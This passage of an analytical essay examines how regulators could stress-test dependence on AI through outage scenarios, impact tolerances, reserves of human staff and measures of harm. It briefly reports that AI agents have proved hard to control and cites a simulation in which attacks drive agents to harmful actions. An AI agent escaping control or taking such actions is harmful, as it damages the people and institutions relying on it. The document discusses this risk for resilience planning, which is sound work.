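**A sudden withdrawal.** On a Monday in January, the AI model that most surgeries use stops working without warning, along with every product built on it. The supplier cannot say when the service will return. It comes back after 30 days. Rival suppliers keep running but have little room for new customers. Winter illness makes the month busy.

Surgeries, laboratories, pharmacies and the ambulance service would all take part, along with their software suppliers and temporary staffing agencies. As in the climate exercise, they would have to assume that their reliance on AI stays as it is on the day of the test. Otherwise a surgery could count its staff as trained because it planned to train them next year. Each organisation would report how much work it could do on the first day, after a week and after a month, and whose help it was counting on.

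A second round would check whether those plans could all work at once. Suppose a region's 100 surgeries each see 120 patients a week. Without AI, a surgery can see 60, or 90 if it hires two temporary typists. Every surgery plans to hire them, so the first-round estimate for the region is 9,000 patients a week, or 75% of normal. But the surgeries need 200 typists between them, and the agencies have 40. Only 20 surgeries can hire both typists, so the region sees 6,600 patients, or 55% of normal.

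In the 15-year erosion scenario, reliance on the AI grows without any breakdown. The AI gets better every year, staff who remember how to work without it retire, and new staff never learn. Fixed assumptions would make no sense because the scenario is meant to explore how reliance changes. Supervisors could instead use the three paths of the climate exercise and ask, at five-year intervals, how much work surgeries could do if the 30-day withdrawal happened then.

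| Share of normal work possible without AI (invented figures) | Now | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early action: surgeries keep staff in practice from the start | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Late action: they start retraining in year 10 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| No action | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In the no-action case, the region would lose 10% of its appointments if the outage happened today and 70% if it happened in year 15. Late action eventually reverses some of this increase, but the region still goes through several years in which an outage would be very harmful. Retraining may also cost more by then, because few people could still teach the old way of working.

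The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline. The table assumes that, with no action, surgeries lose four percentage points a year. If they lost only two, they could still do 60% of their work in year 15, and they would lose 40% of appointments in the outage instead of 70%. Nobody has measured this rate for surgeries, so participants should work through both versions. The rate may also change over time. A surgery might lose very little for eight years and then a great deal when its last experienced secretary leaves, which would be the kind of tipping point that critics found missing from the climate scenarios.

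A withdrawal scenario can show that this year's plans don't fit together, a problem organisations could begin to fix within months. An erosion scenario is better for deciding whether to protect skills while many people still have them. Running only the withdrawal scenario would be a mistake, because a good result now could persuade people that growing dependence was harmless.

### Is a withdrawal plausible?

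Something close to the withdrawal scenario has already happened. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. Users had almost no warning, and nobody knew at first how long the block would last.

The block did little lasting harm. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with developers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get around national blocks rose, so some of the recovery probably came from people using ChatGPT again. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and few organisations had rebuilt their work around it. The withdrawal scenario is roughly the Italian block in a much more dependent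 society, with no easy way around the block.

The withdrawals of 2026 were milder in some respects. In February, OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. Some users were upset, but they could switch to a newer model in the same product. Later that month, President Trump ordered American government agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI products after a dispute over how the military could use them. Some agencies, including the defence department, had six months to stop, and Anthropic challenged the order in court. These cases make it plausible that a company or a government would withdraw a model that people rely on. They are weaker evidence that a whole country would lose one overnight, since most affected users had a replacement or time to find one.

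British MPs worry about a wider loss. *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the House of Commons science committee heard that American authorities could order cloud companies to withdraw services from Britain. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said that Amazon and Microsoft provide as much as 80% of the cloud services the British government buys, and that officials do not know exactly how dependent they are. She also said that the White House had recently blocked Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. If so, foreign control can affect access to AI, but withholding new tools is much less disruptive than switching off a service that hospitals already use.

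The US Cloud Act, which Onwurah described as a legal "kill switch", mainly concerns access to data. An order to stop serving a customer would more likely rely on sanctions or export controls. Such an order would cost American companies a great deal of business and give every other country a reason to leave them. A month without any American AI or cloud service therefore seems much less likely than a month without one supplier, but it can't be ruled out. An exploratory exercise could use the loss of one supplier as its main scenario and the wider loss as a harsher version, whose exact results would be given less weight.

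Supervisors who could not agree on a scenario could use a reverse stress test, which starts from failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. In 2026 the European Central Bank is using one to ask banks which geopolitical events would cut their capital ratios by at least three percentage points. A hospital could likewise work out the shortest AI outage that would force it to cancel urgent operations. If three days would be enough, supervisors would have little need to agree on whether a month-long outage was plausible.

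## Setting the longest tolerable disruption to a service

A hospital that could manage for three days without AI still has to decide whether three days is enough. British financial regulators make firms answer the same question for each service whose loss would seriously harm customers or the financial system. Their rules on operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services going through a breakdown) are useful for testing dependence on AI because they measure disruption in time or harm to users rather than money.

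### How the British rules work

A firm first identifies its important business services, such as letting customers make payments, and maps the people, systems and suppliers that each service relies on. It then sets an impact tolerance, which *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) defines as the maximum tolerable duration or extent of disruption. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms had until March 2025 to be able to stay within their impact tolerances, and regulators expect any firm that still can't to invest until it can.

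As in a bank stress test, the firm assumes that the disruption has happened, so it does not need to estimate how likely it is. Similarly, Finanstilsynet (2024), Denmark's financial supervisor, starts its cyber test at the point where a bank's defences have failed. The assumption is plausible, since the Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists two large disruptions in July 2024 alone: the faulty CrowdStrike update and an outage at Swift, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions.

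Managers also use two other measures that are easy to confuse with an impact tolerance.

| Measure | What it limits | Invented example for a payments service |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The risk that managers choose to run, usually including how likely the trouble is | One outage of more than an hour every five years |
| Recovery-time target | The time engineers may take to restore one system | The customer database works again within four hours |
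| Impact tolerance | The disruption that users can bear once it has happened | Customers can make payments again within eight hours |

A firm can meet every recovery-time target and still exceed its tolerance. If three systems each take four hours to restore, and engineers can only restart them one after another, customers wait 12 hours. Conversely, a bank's database could stay down for two days without exceeding the tolerance if the bank sent payments by another route.

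### Late payments or wrong payments

In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the financial system as a whole, set a tolerance for disruption under which the system should be able to make payments on the day they are due. The Bank then tested what would happen if firms missed that deadline because they could no longer trust their data.

The 2022 test involved providers and users of a retail payments scheme, including some smaller firms, who took part voluntarily. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker, with an insider's help, changes payee details at two firms at once to redirect payments. Staff confirm the attack outside business hours. Firms worked through their responses on paper, and there was no pass mark.

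A bank might have a million payments to send by midnight and know that an attacker has changed 1% of the payee details, but not which ones. If it sends everything, 990,000 payments arrive on time and 10,000 go to thieves, who may withdraw the money before anyone can trace it. If it waits until morning and restores the details from a clean copy, all the payments are late but the thieves get nothing. The Committee had already accepted that forcing a recovery by the deadline might do more damage than missing it, and the test strengthened that view. In March 2023 the Committee revised the tolerance to allow for such cases, and for those where a firm cannot restart until a supplier has recovered.

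A bank can make a late payment less harmful by handing out emergency cash or extending overdrafts. Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to prepare these measures and alternative payment routes, and to check that the routes could carry the extra traffic.

The 2024 test moved to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2024 cyber stress test* describes how firms modelled a suspected attack on settlement, the stage at which a transaction becomes final. Wiles's *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* lists three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one.

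Some firms chose to process nothing during the disruption. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) gives two reasons. Continuing would have made it harder to reconcile the records afterwards, and some firms thought that rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting one customer's payment before another's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replied that putting the payments that matter most for stability first was unlikely to break its rules, and that processing payments rigidly in the order they arrived was more likely to do so.

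The 2022 test gives a good reason to stop a service, but the 2024 test suggests that some firms would stop too readily. To choose well, a firm needs to work out before the attack which payments are urgent and which records it can trust. Wiles reports that the 2024 participants had well-developed plans of their own but did not fully understand the Committee's tolerance or how their decisions could endanger the system.

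Wiles also relays the finding that capital can absorb losses but does not reduce the effects of an operational disruption, which limits the analogy with bank capital. A bank with plenty of equity can compensate people later, but they still can't pay their rent in the meantime. These tests also don't produce a number comparable to the capital ratio. Altiorem's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* says that tests of this type lack a single measure of impact. It would therefore be hard to tell from the two tests whether British payments had become safer between 2022 and 2024.

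### A cloud failure, then an AI scenario

In October 2026 the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a financial industry body, simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider. A longer official test, under way since April 2026, covers the failure of a cloud company and other suppliers, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. All systemically important firms will be invited in rotation, but participation is voluntary.

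The 2027 test will use a frontier AI scenario to examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, Business Quarter reports. Financial authorities also planned a rehearsal in December 2026 of their own response to several simultaneous incidents. The Bank of England said in its November report that AI agents were becoming more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, individually or in groups. It therefore expects cyber and operational risks to become a more prominent threat to financial stability.

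Much of the official concern is about attackers using AI. In May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury warned that the cyber capabilities of frontier models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, and that the models worked faster and at lower cost. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected these capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. A bank could prepare well for such attacks and still have no plan for losing the AI it uses to answer customers.

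KPMG (2026), a consultancy, says that more than nine in ten banking executives believe they could withstand a large AI disruption. But about half have tested only one such scenario, and more than a quarter have tested none.

### When the service runs but gets worse

The main point of Shelby's paper on AI that firms depend on is that a limit on outages does not detect silent degradation, his term for an AI system that keeps running but gives worse answers. In his example, a lender starts to serve a new kind of customer, and its credit model scores them inaccurately because they differ from the people in its training data. The model still answers every application on time, so the lender's monitoring shows a healthy service and no breach of its tolerance for downtime.

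He proposes that firms add a tolerance for correctness by deciding in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as having failed. They would regularly check the model against cases with known answers and switch to a fallback when it performed too badly. He concedes that this is harder when a firm rents a model from a supplier, because the supplier may change the version without telling anyone.

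Shelby argues from invented examples and gives no data on how often AI systems degrade in this way. He may also overstate the gap in the rules. His own definition of an impact tolerance covers the extent of a disruption as well as its length, and the Bank's 2022 scenario involved wrong data rather than an outage. In that scenario, though, someone had already discovered the tampering, and discovery is the difficult part when a model worsens slowly.

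The paper also sorts AI systems by how hard they are to replace. A firm may be able to switch to another model, fall back on people or simpler software, or do neither. Shelby considers a critical service with no alternative the most dangerous case. A bank could put itself in this position by using AI to screen payments for signs of crime and then scrapping its old rule-based software. In his view, a written plan for people to take over counts as an alternative only if there are enough of them, with the skill and practice to carry it out.

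### Two tolerances for emergency calls

The method can apply to a public service such as emergency call triage, where staff decide which patients need an ambulance first. The figures here are invented. A control room receives 100 calls an hour and has eight call handlers on duty. An AI system follows each conversation and suggests how urgent the call is, which cuts the time a handler needs per call from six minutes to three.

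The important service is a quick and correct assessment of each emergency. It relies on the telephone network, the handlers, the AI model and the cloud company that runs it.

The health authority starts with the tolerance for an outage and decides that no caller should wait more than three minutes for a handler. If the AI fails, eight handlers can take 80 calls an hour, so the queue grows by 20 an hour. After 12 minutes, four people are waiting and the next caller will wait three minutes. The control room therefore has 12 minutes to restore the AI or to put two more handlers at their desks. Ten handlers could take 100 calls an hour, and the queue would stop growing. (Real calls come in bursts, so a real control room would need more slack than this.)

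For accuracy, the authority looks at life-threatening calls, which make up about 5% of all calls, or 120 a day. The AI normally ranks 2% of these too low, which affects two or three patients a day. Handlers working alone rank 4% too low, or about five patients a day. The authority sets the tolerance at 4%, because above that level handlers would make fewer of these errors without the AI.

Now an update raises the AI's error rate to 6%, or about seven patients a day. Nobody waits longer, so the tolerance for an outage would not reveal the problem. To detect it, the control room could play the AI 200 recorded calls every night, all from patients whose lives were in danger, and raise an alarm if it ranked more than eight of them (4%) too low. At the usual error rate, chance would cause a false alarm about one night in 50. After the update, the check would have about an 85% chance of catching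 the problem on the first night. With only 50 recordings and the same 4% limit, that chance would fall to 58%, and false alarms would rise to about one night in 13.

Testing the AI on old recordings can detect a change in the model but not a change in the callers, which was the problem in Shelby's lending example. If a new illness had unfamiliar symptoms, the AI could pass every nightly check while misjudging the people who had it. The control room would also need to compare the AI's rankings with what ambulance crews find when they arrive.

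If the alarm goes off, switching to handlers alone would prevent a wrong ranking about once every ten hours, but without more staff a queue would grow by 20 callers an hour. Leaving the AI on until two more handlers arrive, then switching it off, would probably be better. The bank with the altered payee details should stop, because a late payment usually does less harm than a stolen one. In an emergency a late answer can kill, so a worse AI may be better than none for an hour. Both decisions require comparing different kinds of harm, and neither tolerance provides a way to weigh one against the other.

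### Where tolerances fall short

Each firm sets its own tolerances, and firms that depend on one another may choose incompatible limits. The control room can manage for 12 minutes, but its AI supplier may consider a four-hour outage acceptable. A firm could also choose a generous limit because it is easier to meet. Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019) describes an earlier test in which firms differed in their willingness to suspend services when they doubted the integrity of their systems. The Financial Policy Committee's common deadline for payments partly addresses these problems, although the 2024 test showed that firms did not fully understand it. For emergency calls, a health authority would have to set a limit that also bound the supplier.

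Several services may also rely on the same fallback. If the control room and the local health advice line both plan to call in the same two off-duty nurses, each could pass a test on its own, but at least one would exceed its tolerance if an AI system they shared failed.

Eurasia Review's *When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?* raises this problem for banks and proposes a measure called "safe-payment throughput". After a simulated failure of a shared supplier, regulators would count the legitimate payments that all the banks together completed without weakening their required checks. The proposal comes from an opinion writer, but it would adapt well to emergency calls. An authority could count how many calls per hour a whole region assessed both correctly and within three minutes. Long queues and quick but wrong assessments would both lower the count, so the measure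 would cover outages as well as silent degradation.

Stating a tolerance as a length of time also assumes that normal service will return. A bank can extend overdrafts for a day because it expects the missing payments to arrive the next day. If an AI supplier closes permanently, a 12-minute limit on waiting for it is of little use. Shelby recommends exit plans for systems that a firm cannot replace, but such a plan helps only if the firm can switch to another supplier or way of working.

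Slow erosion is harder still to capture, because the time limit starts to run only when something stops. If the handlers gradually forgot how to assess calls alone, the loss would not breach the tolerance for an outage until the AI failed. The tolerance for accuracy might also loosen. The authority chose 4% because that was the handlers' own error rate, so if their rate rose to 10% and the authority reset the limit to match, it would accept an AI that made five times as many errors as the present one. It would do better to fix the limit at 4%. To prepare for a permanent loss of the AI, the control room would need at least ten handlers on every shift who could work without it, since two nurses who can come in for an afternoon would not be enough.

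## Human fallback capacity as the buffer

In banking, a buffer is a resource held in advance to absorb losses. Ten call handlers who can work without AI serve the same purpose in a control room, though people are harder to keep in reserve than money.

### What makes equity a good buffer

| Property of a good buffer | Bank equity | People who could take over from AI |
|---|---|---|
| It exists before the shock | Shareholders have already paid for it | Staff must already have the skill, because training can take years |
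| It absorbs any kind of loss | The same dollar can cover a bad mortgage or a fraud | A benefits officer can't read X-rays |
| Nobody can withdraw it | Shareholders can sell their shares to someone else, but the bank keeps the money | Staff can resign, retire or fall ill |
| Everyone measures it in the same way | Large banks calculate their capital ratios under common rules | There is no agreed measure |
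| It is usable in a crisis | Yes in principle, but banks are reluctant | Yes, if managers call people in and they have nothing more urgent to do |

Skilled staff are in some ways more like a bank's depositors than its shareholders, because they can all become unavailable in the same week, just as depositors can all withdraw their money at once. Staff can all catch flu, for example, or go on strike. Their ability to strike matters for their political influence as well as for the stress test.

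People are a better buffer than equity in one respect. Equity is used up when it covers a loss, but a benefits officer who has just worked without AI for two weeks is probably better at it than before, although tired.

### Ten days without AI

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a day and uses an AI system to help decide them. The test removes the AI for 10 working days, during which 100,000 claims arrive. The agency's impact tolerance is a backlog of 60,000 claims, so staff must decide at least 40,000 over the 10 days, an average of 4,000 a day.

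At first the agency has 100 people who can each decide 50 claims a day without AI. Together they decide 5,000 a day, which leaves a backlog of 50,000, so the agency passes. Some years later, 25 of them have left and the other 75 can each decide only 40 a day. They decide 3,000 a day, the backlog reaches 70,000, and the agency fails.

The agency is now short by 1,000 claims a day, which is the work of 25 people at the current speed. Retraining alone would have to make staff faster than they used to be, because 75 people working at the old speed of 50 claims a day would still decide only 3,750.

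If B is the tolerated backlog, D the number of claims that arrive each day and T the length of the outage in working days, the share of claims that people must be able to handle is

1 − B / (D × T)

Here that is 1 − 60,000/100,000, or 40%. Like a capital ratio, it compares a resource with the load that resource has to support. It corresponds most closely to the ratio a bank needs at the start of a stress test, not the 4.5% hurdle at the end. The invented bank lost a net $40 million in its recession, so it had to start with at least 8.5% to finish at 4.5%. Similarly, the agency has to start with at least 40% to finish with no more than 60,000 claims waiting.

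The agency's ratio can fall without anyone leaving, just as a bank's ratio falls if it lends more without raising equity. Suppose the AI works so well that the agency takes on 20,000 claims a day. The original 100 people could then handle 25% of the claims instead of 50%. If the tolerated backlog is still 60,000, the minimum ratio rises to 70%.

The minimum also depends on how long the outage lasts and how often staff make mistakes. In the table, we assume that every wrong decision comes back during the outage and staff have to decide it again, so we divide the minimum by the share of decisions they get right.

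| Length of outage | No errors | 10% of decisions wrong | 20% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 working days | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| 20 working days | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| 30 working days | 80% | 89% | 100% |

In a five-day outage, the agency would stay within its backlog tolerance even if nobody worked. In an outage of 20 working days, about as long as the month in the withdrawal scenario, the original 100 people would exceed the tolerance even if they made no mistakes. A fixed tolerance therefore makes people a good buffer for short outages but a very expensive one for long outages.

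Some people whose claims the agency wrongly refuses may give up instead of coming back. That would shrink the backlog but make the service worse, so the agency needs a separate limit on errors, as the control room did.

A shortage of one skill may also not show in the total. Suppose 2,000 of the daily claims are complex, and the original staff can decide 4,500 simple claims a day but only 500 complex ones. The total backlog after ten days is still 50,000, within the tolerance, but three-quarters of the people with complex claims are waiting. An authority would have to set a minimum capacity for each kind of work that other staff can't easily take on.

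### Do experienced people get worse?

The agency's decline from 5,000 claims a day to 3,000 is hypothetical, and there is limited evidence on how quickly people lose skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. Fallback capacity can shrink both because experienced staff lose skills and because new staff never learn them.

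The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse at working without AI after they start using it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot these growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, and the study compared examinations done without it in roughly the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

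The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

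Even with AI's help, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the months after it arrived, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Perhaps AI had made them less attentive even when it was on, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates in those months, both with and without AI.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI and showed no clear gain or loss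 after they stopped using it.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had also not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, people would perform worst at the start of an outage and recover as it went on. The Polish result would then be more relevant to a ten-day test.

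Some evidence even suggests AI can help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. With so few doctors, individual differences could explain much of this result.

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises this research as showing that pilots' manual skills stay largely intact, but that they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. However, in a simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew manual approaches less precisely than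 short-haul pilots. Neither study followed the same pilots from before they used automation, so other differences between pilots could also have affected the results.

If benefits officers are like the pilots in the first study, they might process routine claims without trouble but fail to notice when an unusual one makes no sense. A test that used only routine claims would then overstate the agency's fallback capacity.

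### Do new people learn?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a code library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper reports 17%). The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

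How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who let it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the AI. The session took about an hour, so the experiment shows that people learned less about a new tool, not that they lost a skill they had used for years.

An experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) was in effect a very small withdrawal test. Participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant for about ten minutes, and then the researchers removed it without warning. The participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the AI. The method had excluded more weak participants from the group without AI than from the group with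 it, so the researchers ran a second experiment that avoided this problem. The gap was smaller there, at 71% against 77%.

In the second experiment, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants earned the same no matter how many problems they solved, so some of the gap may reflect lost interest rather than lost ability. An agency whose staff had a backlog to clear might see a smaller effect.

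Other trials have had mixed results. Fan describes one with about 1,000 school students, in which those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on an exam, but those whose chatbot had given hints instead of solutions did not score detectably lower. In another, 211 people took a test without AI, and those who had previously been given an AI assistant scored higher. Fan concludes that existing studies cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across a population.

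None of these studies measured how many cases a day people could handle after years of working with AI, which is the number the agency needs. There is no particular reason to expect staff speed to fall by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, but if it did, the original 100 staff would decide 3,950 claims a day and narrowly fail. The agency can more easily establish how many people it has lost, by checking its payroll.

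### Paying for people who are not needed

One objection is that idle staff are expensive. The agency needs 80 people who can each decide 50 claims a day. If the AI could run with no staff, the agency would be paying 80 people all year to prepare for two bad weeks, and managers would soon face pressure to let them go.

Rotation takes far fewer resources if those 80 people already work with the AI. Suppose each decides 125 claims a day with it and 50 without. If everyone worked without AI one day in 20, the agency would decide 300 fewer claims on an average day, or 3% of its normal output. That seems a reasonable loss to accept for keeping staff able to decide claims if the AI fails.

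But it is unclear how much practice is enough. Experts quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI. The Polish doctors already did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If AI did weaken their skills, frequent practice did not prevent it.

Rotation therefore needs drills that measure results. The agency could switch off the AI for a day without warning staff, include some unusual claims, and count how many decisions people get right. It should occasionally do this for a whole week, since the effects of fatigue are hard to measure in one day. Hospitals would often do better to use recorded cases, because real patients might receive worse care during a drill.

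Some skills are not worth this trouble. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accept that people may get slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about broad abilities such as critical reasoning and judgement. The agency could stop practising adding up a claimant's income and concentrate on judging whether the claimant's account is believable.

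### The same people on several lists

The agency could instead borrow people from elsewhere, but other organisations may be counting on them too, as the surgeries did with the temporary typists. Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem when one bank owns a large stake in another. They generally make the owner deduct much of that stake from its capital, because otherwise the same money could appear to protect both banks. A public register of reserve staff could likewise let only one organisation count each person.

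Shared reserves can still save money. Suppose three agencies would each need 20 extra people in an outage. If they use unrelated AI systems, a shared pool of 20 will usually be enough, because their outages will rarely coincide. If all three use the same system, an outage will leave them needing 60 people at once. An authority should therefore check which AI systems agencies use before letting them share reserves.

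### Work that people cannot take back

In some tasks people may never match the AI again, however much they practise. No fraud team could read millions of card payments a day. A doctor's unaided reading of a scan might become so much less accurate than the AI's that patients would find it unacceptable.

During an outage, however, the alternative to human staff is usually no service. A doctor who makes twice as many mistakes as the AI may still be far better than nobody. Simpler software can also do part of the work. Suppose the agency still has an old program that applies fixed rules and can safely approve 2,000 of the simplest claims a day. If the 75 remaining staff can decide 3,000 of the others, the agency handles 5,000 a day and passes. The program counts only if someone maintains it and updates it when the law changes, which managers may see as a waste of money while the AI is working.

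People and simpler software will probably be unable to do some tasks to an acceptable standard. A second AI supplier might be able to take over those tasks in an outage. Otherwise the authority would have to limit how far an essential service relies on the AI, or accept that the service would stop.

### Reserves that nobody wants to use

The economist Charles Goodhart described a traveller who arrives at a railway station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require one taxi to be at the station at all times. Similarly, a bank can't use a buffer that it must always keep full.

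Regulators have tried to avoid this by letting banks use a buffer set above the minimum. But a bank that draws on it faces limits on dividends, and investors may take this as a sign of trouble. When regulators encouraged banks to use their buffers during the pandemic in 2020, few did.

Managers may be just as reluctant to call in reserve staff. Taking 60 people away from other departments is embarrassing if the AI comes back after two hours, so managers may be tempted to wait. Suppose the agency's 100 people all have other work, and its managers wait two days before calling them in. In the eight days left, they decide 40,000 claims, and the backlog ends exactly at the limit of 60,000. If the managers wait three days, the agency fails the test, though it would have passed easily if they had called the staff in immediately.

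A rule made in advance would help, such as calling everyone in once the AI has been down for four hours. The authority should not penalise an agency for a false alarm, which at least gives staff some practice. It should also let the agency fall below 40% for a few weeks after a real outage, so that tired staff can take leave.

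## Scoring harm that has no price

The benefits agency that fails its test leaves 70,000 people waiting for a decision. A control room whose AI gets worse sends some ambulances too late. An authority that has the resources to fix only one has to decide which harm is worse without a common price to compare them by.

### What money does in a bank test

Because a bank stress test measures losses in dollars, supervisors can add different kinds of losses together, such as the invented bank's losses on mortgages, business loans and credit cards. They can also compare one bank with another. And because equity is in dollars too, they can subtract the losses from it to see how much is left.

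A test of dependence on AI must also compare harm with a buffer to show whether people could cope with an outage, as well as how bad it would be. The comparison doesn't have to be in money. A benefits agency can count both harm and buffer in claims, because each claim an officer decides by hand is one fewer in the backlog. Organisations that do similar work can also be compared without money. A minister could rank 20 benefits offices by the share of claims each could decide without AI. Most of the difficulty comes from adding different kinds of harm together, which a test needs to do only if someone wants one total for the whole society.

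Even in banking, total losses leave out much of the harm people care about. The 2009 test measured banks' losses, but not what a family suffers when it loses its home. Similarly, the share of claims an agency can still decide shows whether the service would continue, but not everything people would suffer if it stopped.

### Using prices anyway

To price things that nobody sells, economists often ask people what they would pay for them. British transport officials use this kind of evidence to value preventing a road death at more than £2 million. An authority could likewise ask patients what they would pay to avoid losing an appointment.

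When surveys ask what people would pay to avoid a harm, the answers depend on how much money they have. If 1,000 patients in a rich district would each pay £40 to avoid an outage and 1,000 in a poor district would each pay £10, the same outage counts as £40,000 of harm in one place and £10,000 in the other. Officials can avoid this by using one average value for everyone, but that is a decision about fairness, which survey results can't settle. People also tend to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, and some would refuse to name any price for a fair hearing.

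Insurers can instead use the cost of past incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calculates the expected loss from AI agents (systems that take actions as well as give answers) as severity (the cost of an incident) times probability times usage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) draws on real cases, including settlements of $575 million after a data breach at Equifax and $190 million after one at Capital One. Those breaches exposed the data of about 147 million and 100 million people, so the settlements come to roughly $4 and $2 a person.

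These figures may help an insurer estimate what a similar breach would cost its customer, but they are a poor guide to how much the victims suffered. The paper also reduces expected loss to a "claimable loss" by applying the policy's limits and a discount for doubt about the cause. The insurer would pay nothing if someone wrongly lost a benefit and never complained.

### A bank formula for AI agents

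Nagaraj and Lee keep the form of a bank's calculation but give up the single price. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount the borrower would owe. For a $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss, the answer is $8,000. Nagaraj and Lee propose an equivalent for an AI agent:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

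The probability of at least one harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful and the agent takes *T* steps, the probability is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With a 0.4% chance per step and 12 steps, it is 4.7%.

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can reverse. If staff have a 90% chance of noticing a wrong payment in time and an 80% chance of then getting the money back, they can expect to recover 72% of the payment, and the other 28% counts as severity. The blast radius is the number of things the action can reach, such as accounts or patient records.

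All three factors can get worse together. In the economists' illustrative simulation, an attack raises the chance of harm per step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share from 85% to 25%, and makes the blast radius 2.5 times as large. By their formula, expected harm is then about 240 times its normal level. Attacks affect 3% of the simulated sessions but cause 98% of the worst 1%. Multiplying the average of each factor therefore understates the expected financial loss, giving $838 per session instead of the simulation's true figure of $1,775.

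This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to multiply averages, but it does not solve the problem of scoring harm that has no price. The formula needs separate calculations for lost money, leaked data and broken rules. Nagaraj and Lee argue that fixing an exchange rate between them would only hide a value judgement inside a constant. They also accept that there is little stable evidence on how often agents do harm. But a stress test would assume that the harmful action had happened, so it would need only the severity and the blast radius.

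### Counting people, time and health

The simplest substitute for money is the number of people affected multiplied by how long the problem lasts. Electricity distributors report the minutes of supply their customers lose. In the ten-day test, the agency's 75 remaining staff let the backlog grow by 7,000 claims a day, which adds up to 385,000 claimant-days of waiting. With the original 100 staff, the total would have been 275,000.

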